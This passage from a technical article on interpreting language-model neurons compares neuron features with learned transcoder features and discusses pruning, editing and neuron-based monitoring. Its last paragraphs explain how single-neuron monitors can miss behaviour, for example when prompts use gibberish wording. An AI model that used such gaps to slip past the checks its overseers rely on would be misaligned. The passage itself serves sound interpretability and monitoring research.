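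|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |

In the second half, the share of active features was above 50% for seven of the 13 transcoders. Two transcoders had a smaller share than in the first half.

Neuron features account for so many activations because, on average, they fire more than ten times as often as other features. If 7% of features fire 14 times as often as the rest, they produce about half of all activations. Neuron features can therefore produce most activations without representing most of the concepts in the dictionary.

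Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that the remaining features are less trustworthy, because the features that reappear when a transcoder is retrained with a different random seed are mostly neuron features. This was true of their top-k transcoders. But a transcoder that used the JumpReLU activation function instead had about 67,000 features that reappeared and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of its stable features were not copies of neurons. The paper does not explain what these other features are.

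Another of their experiments tests the third step directly. A language model received ten text excerpts for each of two neurons, then had to identify which neuron a further excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations. A neuron can look monosemantic to someone who reads only its top examples.

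Learned features were also better at detecting specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers picked the neuron and the feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best identified the pair. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with none for the chosen neurons. OPT's detectors for short sequences may therefore not be typical of current models. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons per layer, neurons inside the routed experts reached 20.1%. Having more neurons may allow more of them to specialise, as the competition model predicts, but this is only one model, and it also differs in design.

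### Pruning, editing and monitoring

Engineers who prune a model usually remove the neurons with the smallest average effect, but some of these neurons can matter on rare inputs. Suppose that removing one neuron raises the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, while removing another raises it by 0.001 on every token. The first has an average effect of 0.0002 and the second 0.001, so engineers would remove the first, even though some predictions depend heavily on it.

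In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) measured how much each neuron in the last layer of Pythia-410M influences the loss on rare words. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and recorded how much the loss changed on words below the median frequency. About 1.7% of neurons had an outsized influence, while 87% had very little. This measure covers only rare words, so it doesn't show whether the influential neurons matter any less for common ones. The result does suggest checking rare words separately before removing neurons that look unimportant on average.

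Testing neurons one at a time can also make them look more dispensable than they are, as it did with the neurons that promote vowels after "an". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. Near-duplicates rarely have identical weights, so they may still behave differently on less common inputs. A safer procedure would be to remove neurons in small batches and remeasure the effects of the remaining neurons after each batch.

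Editing has the opposite problem, because a permanent change to a neuron's output vector affects every input on which the neuron is active. In a gated layer, these inputs include those with positive and negative activations, which may have different meanings. Editing the Gemma neuron for "red" and "ted" to change how the model handles colours could also change what it writes about teddy bears.

Editing a single neuron can sometimes control a model's output precisely. Arora and colleagues rescaled the activation of one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions, and in most cases they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. But all the questions asked for state capitals, so the experiment couldn't reveal side effects on other text. Testing an edit requires inputs that cover the neuron's whole range of activity, including weak activations.

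One could monitor a model by watching a neuron and raising an alarm when it becomes active. In a favourable case, Dravid and colleagues used one shared neuron from Pythia-6.9B to find JavaScript in a collection of programs in several languages. They kept the highest-scoring programs until they had as many tokens as the real JavaScript portion. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that it contains all the JavaScript and nothing else. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but wasn't shared across models scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, apparently because it responded to web code more generally.

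This compares only one neuron of each kind, but it shows why a few convincing examples aren't enough to validate a monitor. The researchers also knew in advance how much JavaScript there was, so they could stop the filter at the right amount. A real monitor would lack that information and need a fixed alarm threshold. A high threshold would limit alarms to the neuron's more readable activations but miss weaker ones.

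An inactive neuron is also poor evidence that the behaviour associated with it is absent. In tests by Kervadec and colleagues, gibberish prompts often produced correct answers while activating largely different neurons than ordinary sentences did. A monitor validated only on ordinary wording may therefore miss the same behaviour when the wording is unusual.
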